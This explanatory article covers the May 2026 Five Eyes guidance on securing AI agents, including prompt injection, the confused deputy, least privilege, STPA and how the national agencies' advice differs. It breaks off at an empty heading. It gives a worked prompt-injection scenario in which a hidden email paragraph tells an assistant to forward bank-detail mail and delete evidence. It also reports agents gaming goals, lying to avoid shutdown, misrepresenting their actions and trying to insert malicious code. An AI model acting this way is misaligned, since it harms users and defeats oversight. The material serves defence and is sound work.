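# Government security guidance on AI agents, and how standards bodies are developing ways to evaluate them

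## AI agents, security agencies and standards bodies

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model acts towards a goal, using tools, memory and plans, without a person approving each step. "Agentic AI" is the usual name for the technology as a whole. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and sort mail, and some now run them in defence and critical infrastructure. An agent that can pay bills or delete files may do so by mistake or because an outsider tricked it, so national cybersecurity agencies have begun to publish advice on agents. Six agencies issued the most prominent document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026. Testing institutes and standards bodies are meanwhile working out how to measure whether an agent is secure.

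### How an agent carries out a task

The office manager at a small building firm might ask an AI email assistant to go through the morning's mail and answer any supplier who wants a delivery date.

The core of the assistant is a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in a stretch of text and produces more text in response. An LLM on its own cannot open a mailbox. Everything it does in the world passes through the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. (Some writers say "scaffold".) The work then goes in rounds:

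1. The harness assembles one long text. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, a description of each available tool and any notes from earlier sessions.
2. The model takes in that text and writes a short plan: find the new messages, pick out the suppliers' questions, check the delivery calendar, reply. Below the plan it writes a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and the inputs for it. Here the call is a search of the inbox for everything since seven o'clock.
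3. The harness picks out the tool call, checks it against the assistant's permissions and runs the search. It adds the results to the end of the text.
4. The model takes in the longer text and writes another call, to open a message from a timber merchant. The harness fetches the message and adds its full wording as well.
5. The rounds continue through the calendar and the reply, until the model writes that the task is complete or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

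Memory is whatever the harness stores and feeds back later, such as a note that the timber merchant prefers a phone call. Permissions are the rights that the mail server, calendar and file store grant to the assistant's account. They are easy to confuse with instructions. If the developer's text forbids the assistant to delete mail but its account has the right to do so, the assistant can still delete mail if the model fails to follow the instruction.

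The six agencies describe an agent in much the same way, as an LLM combined with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They contrast agents with generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. They also note that a designer can set conditions, or "triggers", that start an agent working. The building firm's assistant, for example, could start whenever a message arrives, even at night with nobody watching. The agencies add that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a job.

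Two firms can build very different agents on one model. One firm's harness might save every reply as a draft for the manager, while the other's sends replies at once. The same model error would then take the first firm a few seconds to fix but might lose the second firm a customer. Neither firm could learn how its agent behaves by testing the model alone.

### Prompt injection

In the fourth step, the harness put a stranger's words in the same text as the manager's request. Suppose the timber merchant's message also contains a paragraph, in white letters on a white background, with an instruction to find all mail that mentions bank details, forward it to an outside address and delete the evidence. The manager would never notice the paragraph, but the model would process it like the rest of the text. If the model follows the instruction, its next tool calls are a search and a forward. The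 harness runs both because the calls are well formed and the account has permission to send mail.

This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Agent hijacking is the use of prompt injection to make an agent carry out the attacker's task. The six agencies give a similar example, in which attackers put malicious prompts in phishing emails so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware. Attackers can also use web pages, because an agent that searches the web adds what it finds to the text it is processing. The agencies call that route "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from an attack that someone types directly into the system.

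The weakness comes from the way an LLM takes in text. Older software can often keep commands separate from data. For example, a program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. An LLM, however, receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the merchant's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model handles text. Developers make successful attacks rarer by putting markers around the different parts and training models to rank the developer's instructions above anything that a tool brings in. But the markers are also tokens, and the ranking is a learned tendency that a well-worded message may overcome.

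Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction in an email, because some are requests the assistant is supposed to carry out, such as "Please send the delivery date to my colleague at the address below." Whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what the manager would want, and the model has to judge that from the text. Filters that look for malicious instructions have the same problem. The agencies recommend filters, but they write that controls on inputs can only "partially mitigate" the common risks.

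### Least privilege and containment

Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction, so much security advice covers what happens if the model follows one. This advice relies mostly on two older ideas from computer security.

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The building firm's assistant has to read one mailbox and one calendar and reply to suppliers. It does not need access to the payroll folder or the director's mail. The six agencies give two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can access all meeting data when it needs only the data of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

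Permissions an assistant doesn't need are dangerous because an attacker can use them. The person who sent the poisoned message has no account at the firm and could not search its mail directly, but can steer the assistant into doing so. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights manipulates a trusted program with many. The firm's logs would then record ordinary activity by an authorised account, which makes the intrusion harder to spot. The agencies also warn that if the software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision hours later.

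However, least privilege cannot remove a dangerous permission that a task requires. An assistant that answers suppliers must be able to send mail, and that is all this attacker wants it to do. Containment reduces the harm from misbehaviour by limiting what an agent can reach or change. The firm could restrict the assistant to addresses already in its contacts, hold each outgoing message for ten minutes and cap the number sent per day. It could also run the assistant on a machine with no connection to the accounts system. The agencies recommend such isolation to limit the "blast radius" of a failure. They also advise operators to deny agents write access to logs, so that a misbehaving agent cannot erase the record of its actions.

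The main advantage of these measures is that they work whether or not the model detects the attack. They also make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can email only existing contacts cannot reply to a new supplier until a person steps in, and a firm that adds enough limits of this kind may end up paying for an agent that does little more than draft emails.

### Who advises, who tests and who writes standards

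Cybersecurity agencies defend networks and publish advice. AI testing institutes run evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model or agent can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Standards bodies bring experts together to agree on common requirements and methods.

| Body | Where it belongs | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Advises companies and public bodies; can give binding security directions to federal civilian agencies |
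| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of Defense | Gathers signals intelligence; sets security requirements for military and intelligence systems |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency | Advises and helps with serious incidents; has no regulator's powers |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australian government | Gathers signals intelligence; advises and handles incidents through its Australian Cyber Security Centre |
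| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Canada's Communications Security Establishment | Advises the public and industry; helps defend federal networks |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) | New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau | Advises and helps with serious incidents |
| CAISSI, until 2026 CAISI | NIST | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers; helps write guidelines |
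| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | UK government | Tests advanced models and publishes research; cannot forbid a release |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US Department of Commerce | Writes guidelines and develops measurement methods; does not regulate companies |
| ISO and IEC | International; their members are national standards bodies and committees | Publish international standards on which the members vote |
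| ETSI | European; its members include companies and public bodies | Publishes standards for telecommunications and digital technology, some at the European Commission's request |
| CEN and CENELEC | European; their members are national standards bodies and committees | Publish European standards, some at the European Commission's request |

The first six wrote the May 2026 guidance. In practice the roles overlap. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that brought the security agencies into testing. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as "frontier" models, the most advanced class, and the NSA will use it to evaluate new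 ones. Developers take part voluntarily.

CAISSI's remit is broad too. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works on security guidelines, assesses foreign models and has the task of representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. These commercial and diplomatic roles are relevant when its staff take part in international standards work.

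### How CAISI became CAISSI

The American centre, which has changed its name twice, began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the change, described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

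The second change followed the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), in which Trump directed federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports the official reason, given in a White House fact sheet: the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. By the afternoon of 30 September, NIST had renamed its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI had become CAISSI by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That article relayed a report in The Information, a news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

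In the order, "superintelligence" (SI) covers exactly the systems that existing federal law defines as AI, as the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. AI researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability, but the order sets no such threshold. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts and other documents, so both terms will remain in use for years. Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in new material in early December 2026, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A NIST paper on "SI agents" concerns the same technology as an earlier one on "AI agents".

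### Guidance, standards, law and conformity assessment

Guidance is advice from a public body, and it is not binding unless another rule makes it so. A standard is a document, agreed within a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods for repeated use. Standards are normally voluntary, but a law or contract can make them binding. Law binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators can enforce it. Conformity assessment means checking and attesting that a product or organisation meets stated requirements.

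The six agencies can urge the building firm to narrow its assistant's permissions, but the firm may ignore them. A standards committee could specify how to restrict an agent's account and how to test the restriction, and a large customer could then write that standard into its contract with the firm. A legislature could require the firm to keep personal data secure whatever software it uses. An auditor could inspect the assistant and issue a certificate, but only against requirements precise enough to check, unlike "use agents carefully". NIST is trying to supply some of that precision through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February. Its staff look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines that industry-led committees can draw on.

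## The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The firm described the guidance document as the first on the cybersecurity of agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

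The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies wrote the guidance for developers, vendors and operators of AI agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) labels it on the introductory web page as content for government and large organisations. A small building firm is therefore not the intended reader, although much of the advice would suit its email assistant.

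### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

The restriction to low-risk tasks is not entirely clear. The agencies first note that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. Later they recommend controls for "high stakes" actions, which an organisation would hardly need if it kept to low-risk tasks. Their conclusion advises *beginning* with low-risk tasks, and their deployment advice is to expand access and autonomy in phases. TechInformed, a trade publication, took low-risk work to be the starting point. The most natural reading is that low-risk work is the limit for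 now, and that an organisation might later move beyond it in phases. The agencies say that organisations should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role, but they do not say what result would be good enough.

The agencies ask operators to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it, rather than listing which tasks count as low-risk. For the building firm, drafting a reply about a delivery date would probably count as low-risk, since a person can delete a bad draft. Sending the reply is harder to classify, because nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it.

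The agencies have not relaxed the rule since. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition issued in July and last modified in September, still limits agentic AI to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### Five categories of risk

**Privilege risks** come from the access an agent holds. An agent that can approve payments can lose money through an error or an attack. Organisations often grant too much access at the start, and agents can also inherit rights from a role set up for another purpose. Trust between agents spreads the damage, because an attacker who controls one agent can also affect any agent that accepts whatever it sends.

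The agencies discuss stolen identities under the same heading. Agents identify themselves to other software with secret keys or tokens. If several agents share a key that never expires, an attacker who copies it can pose as any of them. Intrusion-detection software may miss this for some time, because it looks for unusual behaviour and the attacker is using a legitimate account.

**Design and configuration risks** come from choices people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, an organisation has an agent sort customer-support requests and look up account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing what it can access, and an attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on permission decisions it stored at start-up, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request.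 The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates them from this one.

**Behaviour risks** arise when an agent does something unexpected or harmful with the access it has. One cause is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. Agents may also misread vague instructions, or give false information to avoid being shut down. The agencies include prompt injection and corrupted training data in this category too, so it covers both agents that go wrong on their own and agents that an attacker has manipulated.

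**Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. The agencies give the example of a group of agents that plan, retrieve information and act. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes them replan repeatedly and pass unclear subtasks to one another until computing resources run short. Some steps fail, an agent makes up the missing result, and the next agent treats it as true. An agent then selects a malicious tool whose output contains further instructions, and the compromise reaches a neighbouring agent and sensitive data. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies warn that they select persuasively described tools more often. Attackers can exploit this to make their own tools more likely to be selected.

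**Accountability risks** arise when nobody can establish what caused an action. Suppose several agents share the work of approving payments and one payment is wrong. Each agent made a small part of the decision and kept its own log. Running the task again may not reveal the cause, because an agent may act differently on an identical prompt. The organisation may then be unable to correct the fault, decide who is responsible or show a regulator that it followed the rules.

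### The procurement agent and the confused deputy

The agencies' longest example of a privilege risk concerns an agent that handles purchasing. It unfolds in five steps:

1. An organisation puts the agent in charge of procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment.
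2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. They treat its approval as sufficient reason to act.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The agencies do not specify the tool, but it could be a currency converter, which few people would think to guard.
4. Through the tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The converter might return an exchange rate followed by a notice that a vendor has new bank details. The agent changes the contract and approves a payment to the attacker's account.
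5. No alert goes off. The audit log shows that the procurement agent changed a contract and approved a payment, which is accurate and looks routine.

The procurement agent is a "confused deputy", like the building firm's hijacked email assistant. It had permission to make payments, and an attacker without that permission used the agent to make them.

The term is much older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Engineers let the compiler write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's home directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission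 to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argued that the code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received the extra right. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. A list of forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy preferred "capabilities", tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no such token to give.

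That remedy works because programmers know which of the compiler's writes serves the user and which serves the company. But an agent's model reads the organisation's instructions and the converter's reply as one text before deciding what to do. David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, makes this point in the agency's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that LLMs are "inherently confusable", so engineers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

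David C favours limits that ordinary software enforces, and he recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion: when an LLM processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The procurement agent would then lose the right to approve payments as soon as the converter's reply came in. The rule would stop the attack, but it would also prevent any agent that reads vendors' emails from going on to approve a vendor's invoice. He accepts that his reasoning rules out some uses, and writes that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for an LLM. His argument is a firmer basis for the six agencies' low-risk rule than general unease about new technology.

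### The patching agent

In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation has an agent install security patches on its devices and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion regardless of who asks.

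The agencies classify this case as a behaviour risk, but the agent did what the request told it to do, and the other categories explain at least as much of the harm. The agent had too much privilege, since installing patches does not require the right to delete firewall logs. There was also a configuration fault, because the designers did not make the system check whether the requester was authorised to order the deletion. Losing the logs also creates an accountability problem for the organisation, because investigators no longer have that record of what the insider may have done on the network.

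An organisation that sorted its risks into five separate lists might treat the deletion as a "behaviour" incident and train the model to refuse suspicious requests, even though narrower write access would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did.

### Controls from design to operation

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group their recommendations into four stages.

**Design.** Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity. The agent's software holds a secret key, and a certificate ties that key to the agent. Before the procurement agent and the payment system exchange data, each proves that it holds its own key, a procedure called mutual TLS. The payment system then checks a registry of approved agents and roles, and refuses any agent or key it does not find there. If five agents shared one password, the log could not show which of them had made a payment,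 and the operator could not lock out one without locking out all five.

An organisation can register only the agents it knows about. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by TechInformed, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Token Security, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, commissioned the survey.

In an appendix of measures to put in place before adopting agents, the agencies also recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends, and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a subtask is complete. Anyone who steals a short-lived credential has little time to use it.

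The guidance says developers should test the agent, restrict it to a list of approved tools and versions, and stop it from changing its own privileges. The agencies also suggest splitting work between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". For example, an agent that reads vendors' mail would be unable to make payments, although it could still pass false bank details to the agent that makes them. Developers should also keep earlier versions of the agent so that operators can roll back to one that behaved well.

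**Deployment.** Operators should give agents little access and autonomy at first, and extend both in phases. An uncertain agent should stop by default and refer the matter to a person. Operators should keep high-risk agents in separate parts of the network.

**Operation.** A central service should check identity and authorisation for each request, not only at start-up. The agent should also supply a fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each privileged call. People should approve actions where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an attacker who hijacked the agent could make it conclude that no approval was necessary. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person has reviewed them, which would have caught the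 patching agent. Operators should log tool calls, memory and decisions as well as inputs and outputs, and use several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with the logs.

### Which risks have weak controls

| Risk | Main controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Narrow permissions; one identity per agent; expiring credentials; a check on every call | An attacker misuses access that the task really does require |
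| Design and configuration | Approved components; separated networks; safe defaults | A component that passed review later turns malicious |
| Behaviour | Input filters; explicit prohibitions; human approval; monitoring | The agent causes harm through actions it has permission to take |
| Structural | Isolation; limits on resource use; validation of messages and outputs | Components that each work properly combine badly |
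| Accountability | Unified logs that agents cannot alter; a named person responsible | The log shows what an agent did but not why |

The best controls are those for privilege and for design and configuration. Ordinary software enforces most of them, and an engineer can check that they work. For example, an expired credential fails regardless of the model's input.

Defences against behaviour risks are much weaker. Identity checks do little against a hijacked agent, because it is still the same agent and holds the right key. The agencies recommend that agents also prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. A hijacked agent would pass that test too, since the attack changed only the model's input text.

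Several of the other measures depend on AI models. The agencies suggest a second agent to check new tasks against policy, groups of agents that check one another's outputs, and approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. However, they warn that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms". If the checking agents take in the same poisoned message, or run on the same model, they may make the same mistake. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that although model-based safeguards make attacks more likely to be detected, a persistent attacker may need only one success.

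Human approval is better protected against a confused model, provided that people check each request carefully. Doshi and colleagues point out that users who receive too many confirmation requests grow tired and approve them out of habit. The content of the request also matters. If the procurement agent presents an invoice with the attacker's bank details already filled in, a manager who checks only the vendor's name and the amount will approve it. The manager would need to confirm the bank details separately, for example by calling the vendor on a phone number the organisation already had on file.

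Monitoring and rollback help mainly after an agent has acted. An operator can restore an earlier version of an agent in minutes, but this does not reverse a payment or undo the leak of a document. Monitoring may also depend on an agent's reports of its own intentions, and the agencies warn that agents can misrepresent what they are doing. The agencies recommend interpretability tools, which help researchers examine how a model reaches a decision, but they also describe agents' decision processes as opaque.

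For structural risks, isolation and resource limits can stop a failure from spreading, but they do not help a designer predict which combination of individually sound components will fail.

### Agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity

The agencies say organisations should handle the security of agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT. Existing frameworks cover access management, monitoring and incident response. A separate AI security team would have to rebuild much of this, and attackers would benefit from any gap between it and the existing security team.

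The agencies' examples support their view. The procurement, customer-support and patching agents all had excessive access or lacked a check on individual requests, and security engineers knew how to prevent such faults long before LLMs existed. Mayer Brown likewise reads the appendix as a set of fairly mature practices that organisations should have in place before adopting agents. TechInformed notes that the identity controls follow "zero trust", an approach in which a system doesn't grant access merely because a request comes from inside the network or from a device the organisation owns.

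The agencies also describe the limits of established methods. Governance rules written for human staff do not always work for agents. Fixed roles do not capture the context in which an agent makes each decision, and agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Catalogues of known threats mainly cover LLM weaknesses and may omit attacks specific to agents. The agencies add that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature and that many methods for evaluating agents are still developing.

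These admissions are compatible with the main claim, because a security team can be responsible for a problem that its current tools do not solve. But a team that folds agents into existing practice risks assuming that old remedies will work for them. David C reports that many experienced web security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases that developers can prevent by keeping commands and data separate. A team that expects an equivalent fix for agents may buy a filter, assume the problem is solved and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

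### STPA: looking for hazards in the whole system

The agencies say that analysing an agent system one component at a time is not enough. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, and its security version, STPA-Sec. For investigating incidents, they recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST).

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. This approach assumes that accidents begin with a failed part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects cases in which no part failed. In one, a car-rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Drivers parked the cars on a ferry and switched off the engines, and when the ferry moved, the devices disabled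 the cars. The ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived, although the cars, the devices and the ferries had all worked as designed.

STPA has four steps, which an analyst could apply to the procurement agent as follows:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them. One loss is money paid to someone the organisation does not owe. The hazardous state is an approved payment with no genuine invoice behind it.
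2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The finance manager sets rules for the agent, the agent commands the payment system, and the payment system reports to the agent. The diagram might reveal that the manager learns about payments only from the agent.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. These are commands that create a hazard when someone gives them, fails to give them, gives them at the wrong time or keeps them up for too long. Here the agent approves a payment to new bank details that nobody has confirmed.
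4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. An attacker may have planted the new details, or a vendor's clerk may have mistyped them.

STPA-Sec adds deliberate attacks to the causes considered in the fourth step. The same remedy often works against attacks and accidents. For example, requiring a person to confirm new bank details with the vendor by phone protects the organisation against both attackers and careless clerks.

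Doshi and colleagues applied STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's coworkers, revealing the reason. No attacker is involved, and each of the three tools works correctly.

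The researchers listed the people affected and what each of them values, then used those values to identify possible losses. From the losses they derived requirements, which they rewrote as rules that software can enforce. One rule bars any email from containing data that should be kept private from its recipient. Another requires one email to every attendee immediately after each change to an event. A program outside the agent would check each tool call against the rules, then block it, allow it or ask the user. It would ask only when a real loss is possible, which should reduce the fatigue that undermines human approval.

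They tested the idea on a mathematical model of the system, with software that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The agent could still move meetings and notify people under the rules. The guarantee depends on correct labels for which data is private, and the researchers had not yet built a program to enforce the rules on a working agent. They also limited their proposal to agents with one narrow task, because precise requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose assistant.

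According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the use of STPA on advanced AI began only recently. The six agencies present STPA under the heading of future risks, in a part of their guidance addressed to security practitioners and researchers.

A wargame gives some idea of how much STPA-Sec can miss. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham ran it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and describe it in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). In the scenario, a swarm of surveillance drones guarded a military base, and an AI agent let one person supervise the whole swarm. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attacking team used an adapted version of the method, with incomplete knowledge of the system.

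The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 attacks succeeded at least in part. In one failed attack, intruders dressed as friendly troops, but the defenders had given their own side machine-readable tags. A more successful plan exploited the fact that the drones left their route to investigate anything ambiguous. The attackers created ambiguous signals in one place and approached from another, and the defenders had no protection against this tactic. This was the kind of flaw STPA is meant to find, because the drones would have done exactly what their designers intended.

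Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and steers attackers towards the whole system instead of the AI model alone. Their wargame had no second group of defenders using conventional threat analysis, so it cannot show whether STPA-Sec caught more attacks than that method would have.

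## How national agencies differ in their advice on agents

The six agencies signed a joint text in May 2026, so their differences are mainly in what each has published separately. The UK's NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) have written the most. Canada's agency reissued the joint text, CISA promoted it to American readers with its own emphasis, and New Zealand's agency hosts the document it wrote with the ASD and the others. These Five Eyes agencies agree on most points but differ over how far an organisation may let an agent act alone, how much it can trust the safeguards inside the model, which actions a person has to approve, and who should act on the advice.

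### An organisation's own agents and attackers' agents

Agencies publish one kind of advice for organisations that deploy agents and another for organisations that attackers' agents may target. An organisation that deploys an agent, such as a building firm with an email assistant, can choose what the agent can access and can switch it off. A targeted organisation has no such control over an attacker's agent and can only secure its own network.

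CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 is of the second kind and covers "agentic offensive frameworks", toolkits such as PentAGI and HexStrike that attackers use to break into systems with agents. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), CISA says these toolkits change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they look for. The toolkits let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each. The defences are therefore familiar ones, such as least privilege, phishing-resistant logins and an end to permanent administrator rights. The FBI followed a day later with a six-step plan called Countershift. The UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, also from November, makes the same point in its title.

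The first kind of advice also covers agents that defend a network, because the defender deploys them and is responsible for what they do. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September, warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though they can still do much with it. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an agent crashes a victim's server, whereas a hospital has to deal with the consequences when its own agent misconfigures the firewall. Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence* reports a similar position from ASD, which supports using AI to detect threats, scan source code and help restore systems, but wants operational limits, sandboxing and strong human oversight for agents.

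### How much autonomy to allow

The joint guidance restricts agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet it also describes expanding their role in phases. In later publications, the agencies resolve this tension differently. Canada's edition keeps the instruction to use agents "only" for such tasks. CISA's advice is to "begin" with low-risk uses, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. Introducing the guide, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was committed to "supporting the US's adoption of AI". In July, ASD (2026) likewise encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cybersecurity, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses of agents before expanding the agents' autonomy, privileges and scope.

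The difference between these two wordings matters to an organisation that wants an agent to approve payments. Under "only", it should not build the agent until the agencies change their advice. Under "begin", it can build the agent in a later phase of the project, and it decides when to start that phase because the joint guidance sets no threshold.

Canada's revision is worded slightly more firmly than the May text but makes no substantive change to the opening recommendations. The May text recommends that organisations adopt agents "with security in mind", while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that they do so "cautiously by carefully assessing its use". The limit on tasks, the intended readers and the five categories of risk are unchanged.

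The UK's position has moved further. On 15 May the NCSC published *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a short summary of the joint guidance. In the text, which New Business carries, the NCSC tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to start with tightly limited pilots.

The summary also advises organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot "understand, monitor or contain". The requirement to understand an agent's actions might, if taken literally, rule out every agent built on an LLM, because the NCSC also writes that the workings of advanced AI are notoriously hard to interpret and that an agent's course of action is even harder to explain. The other two requirements are more practical, since the building firm can find out whether it has a record of every message its assistant sends and whether the assistant can reach the payroll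 folder.

By contrast, the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August followed several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. In one, an agent under test at the UK's AISI tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Earlier that month, the NCSC had listed possible controls in general terms, such as limits on an agent's tools and real-time monitoring, according to Allison's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. The interim advice is much more specific.

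Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, writes that organisations should first work out how much autonomy an agent needs. Some agents only make suggestions, while others work on live systems and make decisions with little or no human involvement. Organisations should then decide how much risk to accept and choose controls to match. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, adds that they should regularly reassess whether the autonomy they have granted is still proportionate.

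Neither Turner nor Mascellino reports that the NCSC's August advice restricts agents to low-risk tasks, and the advice includes controls for higher-risk deployments. The NCSC may have relaxed its position since May, but it is more probably addressing organisations that have already decided to run autonomous agents and need to know how to limit the damage. Still, a manager who reads only the August advice could reasonably conclude that a high-risk agent is acceptable if the controls are strong enough, which is not what the NCSC told organisations in May.

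The August advice gives a concrete way to extend autonomy in phases. An organisation can run its first experiments in office hours, when staff are around to watch, and let agents work at night and at weekends once the controls have proved effective. For example, the building firm's assistant could answer suppliers only in office hours for its first few months, so that the manager would notice a run of wrong delivery dates the same day instead of after the weekend.

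CISA's bulletin on the joint guidance takes a different approach to autonomy, recommending "limiting agent autonomy" by denying agents broad or unrestricted access. However, autonomy and access are separate. An assistant that sorts mail into folders all night has a lot of autonomy but very little access, while an agent that can reach every financial system but needs approval for each step has broad access but little autonomy. An organisation that only restricts access still hasn't addressed how long an agent may run unsupervised.

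### Safeguards built into the model

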